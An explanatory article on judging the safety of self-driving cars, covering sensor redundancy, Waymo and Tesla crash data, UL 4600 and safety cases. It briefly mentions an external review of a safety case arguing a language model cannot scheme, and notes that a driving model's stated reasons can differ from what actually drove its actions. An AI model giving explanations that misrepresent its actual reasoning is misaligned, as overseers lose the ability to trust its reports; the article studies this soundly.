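Tesla puts the most trust in a single learned system, which relies on cameras. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued in August 2025 that radar and lidar make a car less safe, because the car can't determine which sensor is right when their readings conflict with those from the cameras. Wayve, a British developer, also favours end-to-end learning and argues that a learned system can adapt to new cities and vehicles without detailed maps or hand-written driving rules.

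Musk is right that disagreement between sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but a car can slow down without knowing. Whether this prevents more harm than it causes depends on how often it catches real errors and how often the car brakes needlessly.

Waymo and Nvidia combine learned driving with separate checks. In December 2025, Waymo described an onboard layer that validates the paths its learned models generate. Nvidia's system for Mercedes, presented in January 2026, runs a conventional safety stack in parallel with an end-to-end one. An assessor would still need to know which sensors, training data and intermediate results the learned system and its check share.

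Mobileye goes further in separating perception. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) distinguishes redundancy from sensor fusion, which combines all sensors into one model of the surroundings. Mobileye uses two channels, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. Each builds its own model and applies RSS to it. The company ran a separate test fleet for each channel to make sure that either could drive alone. It expected to need tens of thousands of hours of validation data instead of millions.

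In Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the camera system is the "backbone", and the radar and lidar system is an addition that lengthens the time between failures. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the two systems to an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. But both phones can lose their signal in the same tunnel. Similarly, neither camera nor lidar can detect a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van. Lidar and radar also don't normally read the colour of a traffic light.

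Even with separate perception systems, the car still has to choose a path. Mobileye notes in a description of its driving AI that a majority vote fails if three systems propose turning left, turning right and going straight on. Its design uses a Primary system to propose a path, a Guardian to check it and a Fallback to supply another if the Guardian rejects the first. No single failure should then put the car on a dangerous path, because if the Primary is wrong, the Guardian has to miss the error or the Fallback has to be wrong too. The arithmetic of shared failures applies both to the Primary and Guardian and to the Primary and Fallback.

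Aidoptation, a company that grew out of driverless racing, keeps AI out of driving decisions. Popa (2026) reports in *EU's first Level 4 self-driving highway test* that the company's car uses deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. Engineers can repeat a failure exactly and trace the rule that caused it. The car still has to turn data from its lidar, radar and cameras into a picture of the road, and a deterministic planner can't avoid a lorry that is missing from that picture.

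The company concentrates on motorway emergencies. *High-Speed, Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (Senofieni, 2026), by its chief technology officer, presents a system developed at 80–100% of the tyres' grip, with more than 1,000 simulated high-speed scenarios. The system addresses a weakness of simple fallbacks, since hard braking at 120 km/h may not be enough to avoid a stationary lorry and a swerve can exceed the available grip. But the evidence is early. The Belgian permit from July 2026 covers 100 kilometres of mapped motorway with a backup driver on board, and Senofieni plans the first full working proof of concept for January 2027.

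## What supervised and driverless road miles can prove

Simulated failure rates and claims that two systems fail independently rest on assumptions, many of which engineers can check only on real roads. The strength of the evidence from those road miles depends on who could have intervened while the car was driving.

| Kind of mile | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with a customer at the wheel | What the stack meets on the road; the crash rate of driver and stack together | The stack's own crash rate |
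| Test, with a trained safety driver | Where the stack goes wrong; an estimate of the crashes the driver prevented | How the car copes after the moment the driver takes over |
| Driverless | The crash rate of the whole service, with its backups and remote staff | The rate on other roads or with other software |

### Crashes with a driver in charge

A supervised crash rate measures the human and the machine together, and it can be just as hard to tell which of them caused a single crash. In June 2026, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that federal investigators found he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

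In October 2026 a Tesla hit a patrol car on Interstate 80 in California. According to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*, the driver said he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) reports that the car had entered a four-lane closure, and that accounts differ on whether Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised system, was active. If FSD was active, it made an error that the driver failed to catch.

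Outsiders may learn little about a crash even when the manufacturer confirms that its system was on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data show that driver assistance was engaged, but details were redacted.

Customers also choose where to switch the system on. Suppose they use it on freeways, where they would crash once per million miles without it, and drive themselves in town, where they crash five times per million miles. The supervised miles will have one-fifth the crash rate of the manual miles even if the system makes no difference.

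### Interventions as evidence

An intervention, or disengagement, reflects a person's decision to take over, which is not always a response to an error. A customer may take over out of impatience. A safety driver follows company instructions, so two companies with the same stack can log very different intervention rates if one tells its drivers to act at the first doubt and the other tells them to wait. A falling rate is evidence of improvement only if the routes, drivers and instructions have stayed the same.

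To find out what an intervention prevented, a developer can replay it:

1. Rebuild the scene from the log, up to the moment the driver took over.
2. Let the same version of the stack carry on in simulation, with other road users who react to it.
3. Repeat the run with small changes in how those road users behave.
4. Record how many runs end in a collision, and how severe each one is.

Suppose safety drivers intervene 1,000 times in a million miles, and the replays give an average crash probability of 2% without the intervention. The drivers then prevented about 20 crashes. An average American vehicle is in about 3.3 police-reported crashes over that distance, so this stack is far from ready, even though 98% of the interventions were probably unnecessary.

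The result depends heavily on how the simulated road users behave. If the stack creates 200 conflicts and the simulated road users avoid a crash in 90% of them, the replay shows 20 crashes. If real people would avoid only 80%, the true figure is 40. The replay also departs from the recorded path, and reconstructed images are least reliable away from that path. If the driver intervened earlier, more of the replay is guesswork.

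The developer can check this method by also replaying difficult moments in which the driver did not intervene and seeing whether the simulation reproduces what really happened. These replays should include near misses, because a list of interventions leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

### Waymo's driverless record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The calculations in the last column below use the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures and take the human rate as exact.

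| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The first row rests on only three crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58, and chance can't explain a difference that large. The results for individual cities are less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two there, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time.

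Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one. At the national rate, human drivers would have had between four and five fatal crashes over this distance. A single fatal crash involving Waymo would leave the comparison short of 95% confidence.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. These are the main groups of crashes with an injury:

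| Type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. The table doesn't show how often the Waymo car was the one hit from behind, which an assessor would want to know because needless braking can cause such crashes. The pedestrian result, with an interval of roughly 85% to 97%, is strong evidence about the service as a whole. It doesn't test the case of a pedestrian hidden by a parked van, because Waymo doesn't report how often its cars encountered hidden pedestrians.

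### How the comparison is matched

Crash rates vary so much by place and road type that the choice of human benchmark can determine the result. Waymo matches the benchmark to its own driving in several ways.

- **Place.** Waymo uses state crash and mileage records for the counties where it operates, then weights them by where in each county its cars drive. The resulting human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.
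- **Road type.** The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.
- **Reporting threshold.** Waymo has to report contact that causes any damage, while American police never hear of 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The comparison therefore uses injuries and airbags, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the missing 32%.
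- **Unit.** Both sides count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. Waymo leaves out cars that were legally parked or that nothing touched, because police data leave them out too.

Without the correction for unreported injuries, the 82% reduction becomes 74%. Against the national average of 0.93 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, also uncorrected, Waymo's rate would be only 28% lower. The local benchmark is the better one, but most of the 82% reduction depends on the accuracy of that benchmark. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so others can recalculate the reduction.

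Some mismatches remain between Waymo's driving and the human driving it is compared with. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but the mileage records don't allow an adjustment for time of day. Waymo's cars are sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this probably explains little, because the reduction in airbag crashes was as large as the reduction in injury crashes. The age of the cars also seems to explain little. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those for recent models.

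The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo accepts that the comparison shows an effect on the status quo, and that whether its cars are safe enough is a separate judgement. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Police-reportable crashes were 68% less frequent than for human drivers across four cities, but more frequent in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin results cover different years and different types of crash, so both may be correct, but a developer entering a new city shouldn't assume that the fleet's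 average will hold there.

Waymo also combines all its software releases in one total. It had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At the overall rates, a release in service for those months would have had about 34 injury crashes and perhaps one serious crash. If a new release doubled both rates, the increase in injury crashes would soon be noticeable, but the increase in serious crashes could go unnoticed for a long time.

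### How far a record transfers

UniAD and SparseDrive are research designs with no driverless record of their own. Waymo has the best record available, but it is weak evidence for these designs because Waymo adds lidar, radar, a layer that checks the learned planner's paths, and remote staff. Quartz also reports analysts' caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record shows that a service built partly on learned planning can have few injury crashes on city streets, but not that the learned planner could do the same without these additions and limits.

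Tesla's system is closer to UniAD, since it relies on cameras and one network trained end to end. How closely the two match internally is unclear, because Tesla discloses little about its network's intermediate outputs. Tesla's long road record also comes from supervised driving. The early miles of its Austin robotaxi pilot count as test miles, not driverless miles, because a safety monitor was on board. Condon wrote in July 2026 that Elon Musk was preparing to turn hundreds of thousands of customers' cars into fully automatic vehicles. Road evidence for that step would need separate totals for miles with a monitor in the car and miles with nobody in the car who could intervene, along with the crashes in each group.

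In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis. Their cars use lidar as well as cameras, whereas SparseDrive uses only cameras. The companies tend to announce ride counts, fleet sizes and kilometres driven, which show how much the cars are used but not how often they crash. A comparison with human drivers like Waymo's would also need crash counts by severity and local data on how often human drivers crash on the same kinds of street.

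### Crash counts without miles

American federal data have the opposite gap. Companies must report certain crashes that involve driving automation, but NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) gives crash totals without mileage. It lists 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems from mid-June to the end of 2025.

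The crash counts are compatible with either group having the higher crash rate. If the automated systems drove 100 million miles in that time, their rate would be 5.2 crashes per million miles. The Level 2 systems' rate would be 0.2 if they drove 4 billion miles, which would make the automated systems look 26 times worse, or 15.7 if they drove only 50 million, which would make the automated systems look three times better.

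Mileage alone wouldn't make the comparison fair. The reporting threshold is lower for automated systems and includes crashes with only minor damage, and some of their crashes happen with a safety driver on board. A robotaxi company can inspect every car after each trip, whereas a carmaker may never hear about a customer's crash. NHTSA has found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may lead to under-reporting, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (IT之家, 2026). The reporting rules also changed in June 2025, so the totals can't be compared with those of earlier years.

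The reports are more useful for finding patterns than for ranking systems. By July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with companies under the new rules had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo's cars had trouble with roadworks well before the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in April and May. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 entries into these areas. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May to update the software.

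The problem came back after the service resumed, when three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* confirms the ban. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, which the order didn't require. The company had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, a CNN report.

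None of this contradicts the 82% figure, because the comparison covers surface streets and a car that drives past cones without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. These incidents show one way crash data can be incomplete, and such data would also omit a driverless car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

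Even if nobody was hurt in any of the 13 entries, that would be weak evidence of safety, because the true chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Workers were on foot in the road, so the regulator had good reason not to wait for a crash.

Confidence intervals usually assume independent events, but cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same cones. The three cars that entered one closure on Route 101 therefore provide little more information than one car would. To show that a fix works, Waymo needs data from many different closures, just as testing the parked-van requirement takes thousands of different runs.

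Supervised test miles are well suited to finding planning errors. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo is still testing with trained specialists. If the planned path leads into a closure, the log records the error before the specialist brakes, so there is less need to guess what would have happened without the intervention.

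### The fatal crash on Interstate 80

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old man who was trying to cross Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The driver said that FSD was on. According to the California Highway Patrol, dashcam video showed the car braking and steering left before it hit the man at 70 mph, and at least one other vehicle hit him afterwards. This account comes from *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80* (Barmann, 2026), which draws on NBC Bay Area, the San Francisco Chronicle and a Highway Patrol statement.

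The crash is well documented except for the role of FSD. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Told CHP Full Self-Driving Was Active in Fatal I-80 Crash* (2026) likewise attributes the claim that FSD was active to the driver, and the crash in Katy shows why a driver's word isn't enough. The published accounts also don't establish whether the software or the driver braked and steered. If the software did, it detected the man too late, but if the driver did, the software may have missed him altogether. The car's logs should settle both questions, because they can show whether FSD was engaged, how the pedals and steering wheel moved, and when the network first detected a person.

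An assessor would then ask whether a careful driver could have stopped. A car travelling at 70 mph and slowing at 6 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop if braking starts after half a second, and nearly 130 metres if it starts after 1.5 seconds. At that hour, the man may not have been visible from so far away. If he wasn't, the better question, as with the parked van, is whether the car should have been going more slowly.

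One death also can't show whether FSD is more or less dangerous than human driving. In the US, on average, about 17 vehicles are involved in fatal crashes for every billion miles driven, so any widely used system will have some fatal crashes. A fair comparison would require FSD's mileage and a count of all its fatal crashes, matched with human driving by road and time of day. Tesla has the mileage, but Barmann reports that two US senators urged NHTSA in June not to judge FSD by the company's "hand-picked metrics".

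A group of similar crashes can reveal a defect before anyone knows the crash rate. NHTSA is investigating FSD's performance in poor visibility after several crashes, including a 2023 crash in Arizona that killed a pedestrian in sun glare. Investigators should check whether darkness similarly contributed in Vallejo.

### Checks for a published safety figure

1. Establish who could intervene. If the total mixes supervised, test and driverless miles, ask for each separately.
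2. Look for both the events and the exposure, from the same cars over the same period.
3. Compare the roads with those in your own ODD. A record from surface streets can't support a claim about freeways.
4. Make sure that both sides count the same thing: vehicles or crashes, police reports or every scrape.
5. Turn percentages back into counts. "100% fewer" may mean none where two were expected.
6. Recalculate the result without its most favourable adjustment. If the advantage disappears, the adjustment needs its own evidence.
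7. Find out which software and hardware produced the miles, and how many of them belong to the version that will drive.
8. Ask for dangerous events that leave no crash report, such as entries into closed roads, red lights run and emergency vehicles blocked.
9. Treat harm prevented as an estimate. Waymo (2026) bases a claim about people spared injury on 841 "estimated injury-causing crashes prevented", assuming at least one injured person in each. Nobody can observe those crashes. The number is the human benchmark minus Waymo's own count, so any error in the benchmark carries straight over.

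## Assembling the safety case and judging it

Simulated runs, brake tests and road miles each provide evidence about a different part of a driving stack. A safety case combines them into one written argument that the stack is safe enough for a stated use. An assessor can then check which result supports which claim, and where support is missing.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the shuttle slows down enough to stop for anyone who steps out from behind a parked vehicle". Evidence is something people have observed, such as the logs of 3,000 simulated approaches, and the argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim. Developers usually arrange these as a tree, with one top claim, layers of subclaims under it and evidence at the bottom.

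*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter version of this method, in which the subclaims at each step should guarantee the claim above them, not merely make it likely. Suppose a developer argues that a shuttle is safe because it copes with each of 40 listed hazards. This follows only if the list is complete, so the tree needs another claim, "there are no other serious hazards", with its own evidence. Nobody can prove that claim for a learned planner, but writing it down shows an assessor where the argument is weak.

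Developers who follow Assurance 2.0 also record defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the possibility that the 3,000 runs used last month's network. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a track test in which the shuttle passed a van too fast. Developers have to answer each defeater with better evidence, or change the vehicle or the claim. They record any remaining doubt in the case as a residual doubt, which someone must examine and explicitly accept.

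Evidence is only useful if it would probably have turned out differently had the claim been false. One measure of this that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

weight = (P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

P(e|c) and P(e|¬c) are the probabilities of getting evidence e if claim c is true and if it is false. The weight is near 1 for strong evidence and 0 for worthless evidence. Suppose the developer claims that the shuttle fails to stop in one approach in 10,000, and the alternative is one in 1,000. The chance of 3,000 runs without a failure is 74% if the claim is true and 5% if the true rate is one in 1,000, which gives a weight of 0.87. If there is also a 20% chance that the simulator can't reproduce the failure at all, these probabilities become 79% and 24%, and the weight falls to 0.54. A good open-loop score might be 90% likely for a safe planner and 80% likely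 for an unsafe one, which gives a weight of only 0.06. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend exact numbers in most cases, because "low", "medium" or "high" is usually enough to expose weak evidence.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a standard for building and evaluating the safety cases of vehicles that drive without supervision. GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) lists the March 2023 edition as current. The standard prescribes topics, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the validation of machine learning. But according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it has no pass/fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk.

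Under UL 4600, a system is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this leaves the meaning of "safe" to whoever writes the case. Two developers could conform to the standard with crash targets that differ by a factor of ten, so an assessor has to judge the target as well as the argument.

The scope text in GlobalSpec's *UL Standards & Engagement Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600* includes any infrastructure and support services on which safety depends, so maps and remote staff belong in the safety case. It excludes the vigilance of human drivers and describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

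UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). These are measurements taken during service that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. For the parked van, one indicator could be the share of approaches in which the shuttle is going too fast to stop if someone steps out. If that share exceeds its limit, the claim is false even if nobody has stepped out yet.

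### A worked case: the driverless shuttle

Suppose an operator wants to run 20 driverless shuttles on mapped urban roads, by day, at up to 50 km/h. The shuttles' planner resembles SparseDrive. The developer has added backup hardware, remote staff and a monitor with its own lidar and radar. All the numbers in this case are illustrative.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes global limits on risk from limits for particular scenarios. The shuttle needs both, because its average risk can be low even if it behaves dangerously in some scenarios. The top claim of its safety case could read: "On the listed streets, by day and at up to 50 km/h, this release contributes to at most 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and meets the agreed requirement in every listed scenario." Five subclaims support this claim.

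| Subclaim | Main evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain: the shuttle drives only where and when it can cope | Survey of streets and sight lines; tests at dusk, in fog and at new roadworks | Low sun counts as "day", and the map may be out of date |
| Planner: at most 100 dangerous errors per million miles | Varied closed-loop runs; track tests; supervised miles with this release | The simulator may not reproduce the planner's real errors |
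| Monitor: catches at least 95% of those errors | Dangerous errors from supervised driving, replayed through the monitor; rate of needless stops | Planner and monitor may miss the same person |
| Hardware: the shuttle stops safely after any single fault | Faults inserted on a test track; analysis of shared causes | One electrical fault may disable both computers |
| Operations: staff maintain the shuttles, help stopped ones and halt the service when necessary | Inspection records; drills with all 20 shuttles calling at once and with the connection cut | Staff may approve an unsafe path |

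UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up risks, so the developer divides the limit of 0.5 crashes among the sources of risk. Planner errors that the monitor misses get 0.25. Driving outside the domain, needless braking, hardware faults, operations and hazards nobody has listed get 0.05 each.

If the planner makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles, the monitor misses 5% of them, and one in 20 missed errors injures someone, there will be 0.25 injury crashes per million miles, which is exactly the share available. If the monitor misses 20%, there will be 1.0, twice the limit for the whole shuttle. An assessor should therefore question the 95% catch rate first. Supporting that rate requires observing about 60 dangerous errors, with the monitor catching all of them. At one error every 10,000 miles, that takes 600,000 supervised miles, or 300 days for 20 shuttles each driving 100 miles a day.

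SparseDrive's published scores contribute almost nothing to the planner's subclaim, because they come from a different network on different roads and aren't crash rates. The evidence has to come from the release that will carry passengers. For the parked van, the list of defeaters might look like this:

| Defeater | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The 3,000 runs used the previous network | Undercutting | Repeat them with this release |
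| The runs assume that people become visible 12 metres ahead, but on two streets the distance is 8 metres | Undercutting | Lower the speed there from 34 to 26 km/h, or remove the streets |
| On the track, the shuttle passed a van at 45 km/h | Rebutting | Correct the planner or add a speed rule, then test again |
| People may step out in ways that nobody has listed | Undercutting | Accept as a residual doubt and log new kinds of event |

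At launch, the top claim has to rest on the subclaims because the operator won't have driven enough miles to support it directly. Showing with 95% confidence that the shuttles contribute to fewer than 0.5 injury crashes per million miles takes six million driverless miles without such a crash, and 20 shuttles would need more than eight years to drive them.

### From Level 2 to Level 4

The same planner could support a Level 2 product with much less evidence.

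| Part of the case | Enough for Level 2 | Add for Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | System and attentive driver together are acceptably safe | System is acceptably safe alone |
| Operating domain | Stated limits, with warnings to the driver | Tests showing that the vehicle detects its limits and stops or refuses to start |
| Planner | Errors are rare, and drivers can correct them in time | Rate of dangerous errors with nobody to correct them, and evidence for every listed hazard |
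| Supervision | Tests showing that ordinary drivers watch the road and take over | Independent monitor, with a measured rate of failures it shares with the planner |
| Hardware | Driver can still brake and steer after a fault | Second computer, brakes, steering and power supply, with fault tests that end in a safe stop |
| Operations | Servicing and a channel for reporting incidents | Inspections, remote staff, emergency drills and authority to halt the fleet |
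| Road record | Crash rate of driver and system together | Estimate of the crashes that supervisors prevented, then driverless miles in stages |

A developer can't build the Level 4 case by adding the last column to the middle one. Evidence that drivers stay alert supports the Level 2 case but is useless once there is no driver. Any claim about the planner that relied on a driver to correct it also needs new evidence, even though the network is the same. UL 4600 is of little help with the Level 2 case because it doesn't cover driver vigilance.

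### The SimLingo patterns

A safety case pattern is a reusable piece of argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two patterns for driving models that take instructions in words. Its example is SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images and comments on its driving.

The first pattern is used to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse when a pedestrian is behind the car, and the second that it accepts safe ones. Using both makes sense because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but be useless. Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation. For SimLingo, Yu and colleagues considered nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. They also extended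 the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", the expected outcomes of safe instructions.

The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use in the CARLA simulator, so the argument doesn't extend to a real car. The method's evidence comes from the system's existing documents and outputs, and Yu and colleagues describe no new test of whether SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions. They leave ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicting perception, uncertainty and explainability to future work.

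*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provided counter-evidence in October 2026. It tested several models in an extended version of CARLA, giving each two different but feasible instructions in the same scene. The pairs help show whether a model is responding to the instruction, since a car that always turns left will follow every instruction to turn left. SimLingo carried out 7.8% of individual instructions, but both instructions in only two of 192 pairs. In six further tests, an instruction conflicted with safety. The six main models responded correctly in only three of their 36 runs, each time by refusing. Another research model, LMDrive, accounted for two of the three, so SimLingo responded correctly in at most one of its six runs.

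This result is a rebutting defeater for the claim that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions, though not a strong one. Six exploratory tests on unfamiliar maps can't give a reliable failure rate, and a model that handled half of such requests properly would do this badly about 11% of the time. But a developer can't dismiss the result as irrelevant, because You and colleagues used the same kind of simulated environment that Yu and colleagues name as their context.

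A model's stated reasons, such as SimLingo's comments, don't count as evidence on their own, because a model can write "slowing for the pedestrian" when it would have slowed anyway. They must be tested by experiment, for example by erasing the pedestrian from the images and checking whether both the comment and the speed change. Comments are more useful for finding faults. If the model repeatedly describes an empty road while someone is crossing, an engineer has a good reason to investigate.

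### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the method Waymo uses to approve driverless releases. It has twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three groups:

- **Engineering:** hazard analysis, cybersecurity, and verification of requirements.
- **Driving:** collision avoidance compared with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver; predicted crash rates; obedience to traffic rules; behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists; situations that could cause severe injuries; and stopping or getting stuck in traffic.
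- **Known problems and live service:** software bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause; unresolved risks, with deadlines; and field monitoring that can suspend the service.

The person responsible for each method reports on the release. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board also sets conditions on which parts of the operational design domain to include, how many miles the fleet may drive, how to divide those miles among cities and how quickly to introduce the release. Limiting the miles reduces the number of people an undiscovered fault can hurt.

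Failing a single criterion doesn't formally block a deployment, although single events have blocked deployments. The board judges all the results together because Waymo doesn't think all the risks can be combined into a single total yet. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, so an outsider can't repeat the decision, and another company could adopt all twelve criteria and approve a much more dangerous car. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness.

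Waymo's safety case also differs from the shuttle's in its main purpose, which is to argue that the review process reliably identifies releases that are safe enough. The twelve criteria are the branches of this argument. The freeway roadworks problem, which came back in 2026 after a software update, is a reason to doubt part of it.

### How an assessor judges a case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's safety case for a language model. An assessor can apply their main steps to the shuttle's safety case.

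1. Check the scope. Establish which release, streets, hours and fleet size the case covers, what decision it supports and how long it stays valid. Draw the whole system, including maps, remote staff and depots. If the shuttle needs something that the case leaves out, the top claim has no support.
2. Trace claims to raw evidence. Choose claims at random and follow each one down to the original logs. If 15 of 150 claims have faulty evidence, checking 30 gives a 97% chance of finding at least one. Rerun some of the tests, including some that the shuttle passed.
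3. Seek counter-evidence. List the ways the shuttle could hurt someone before reading the developer's list, then compare the two. Next, write the best case that the shuttle is unsafe. It might start with winter afternoons, when low sun impairs the cameras, lidar can't detect anyone behind a van and children are running home from school.
4. Test independence. Find out which sensors, labels and training scenes the planner and monitor share, and whether any test scenes were in the training data. Then disturb one shared input at a time, for example with glare, and count the dangerous plans that the monitor misses.
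5. Decide on conditions. The assessor could exclude hours of low sun and limit the first stage to 100,000 miles. If the shuttle just met its crash limit, the chance of contributing to an injury crash in that distance would be about 5%, so even one should suspend the service. A stage without one proves little, because a fleet ten times as dangerous would have a 61% chance of the same result. The decision should name each residual doubt and the person who accepted it.

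Counting defeaters is a poor substitute for the last step. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that counts resolved defeaters out of the total. A developer could score 19 out of 20 by resolving trivial defeaters while leaving open whether the planner and monitor miss the same people.

### Objections to safety cases

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to interpret evidence in its favour. To counter this confirmation bias, Bloomfield and Rushby require counterclaims and counter-cases throughout development, because outside reviewers mostly arrive near the end. Waymo has a separate team of safety experts write the case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Both measures should help, but all of these people work for the company that wants to launch, so an assessor with no stake in the launch still needs to look for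 defeaters.

Critics also worry that a large, well-organised argument can take the place of measurement. Chen applies Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's end-to-end system with a scheme that produces at least 150 subcases. The published part on testing supports its claims with staff CVs and checks of their competence. Competent testers matter, but evidence of their competence does not show whether the car stops for pedestrians.

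A safety case needs both arguments and measurements. A simulated failure rate means little without reasons to trust the simulator, and nobody can measure a very low injury rate before launch. But each branch of the argument about the shuttle's driving should still end in a result that could have shown the claim to be false, such as the speed at which the shuttle passes parked vans.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because companies have good reasons to protect source code and security details, but they can also withhold data that outsiders need to judge safety. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo acknowledges that it claimed confidentiality for data on its cars' stoppages in January 2026. The filing discloses that first responders had to move two Waymo cars by hand during the San Francisco power cut.

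A company can instead show confidential material to an independent auditor. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD examined its safety case programme over several months, reviewing policies and interviewing staff. The auditors confirmed that the programme followed industry guidance and an international standard for assurance cases. The audit is evidence that Waymo follows a sound process, but the announcement includes no finding about how often its cars would crash. The shuttle's operator could also publish the top claim, the crash target, the residual doubts, and the miles and crashes for each release without revealing source code.

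## What regulators require before approval

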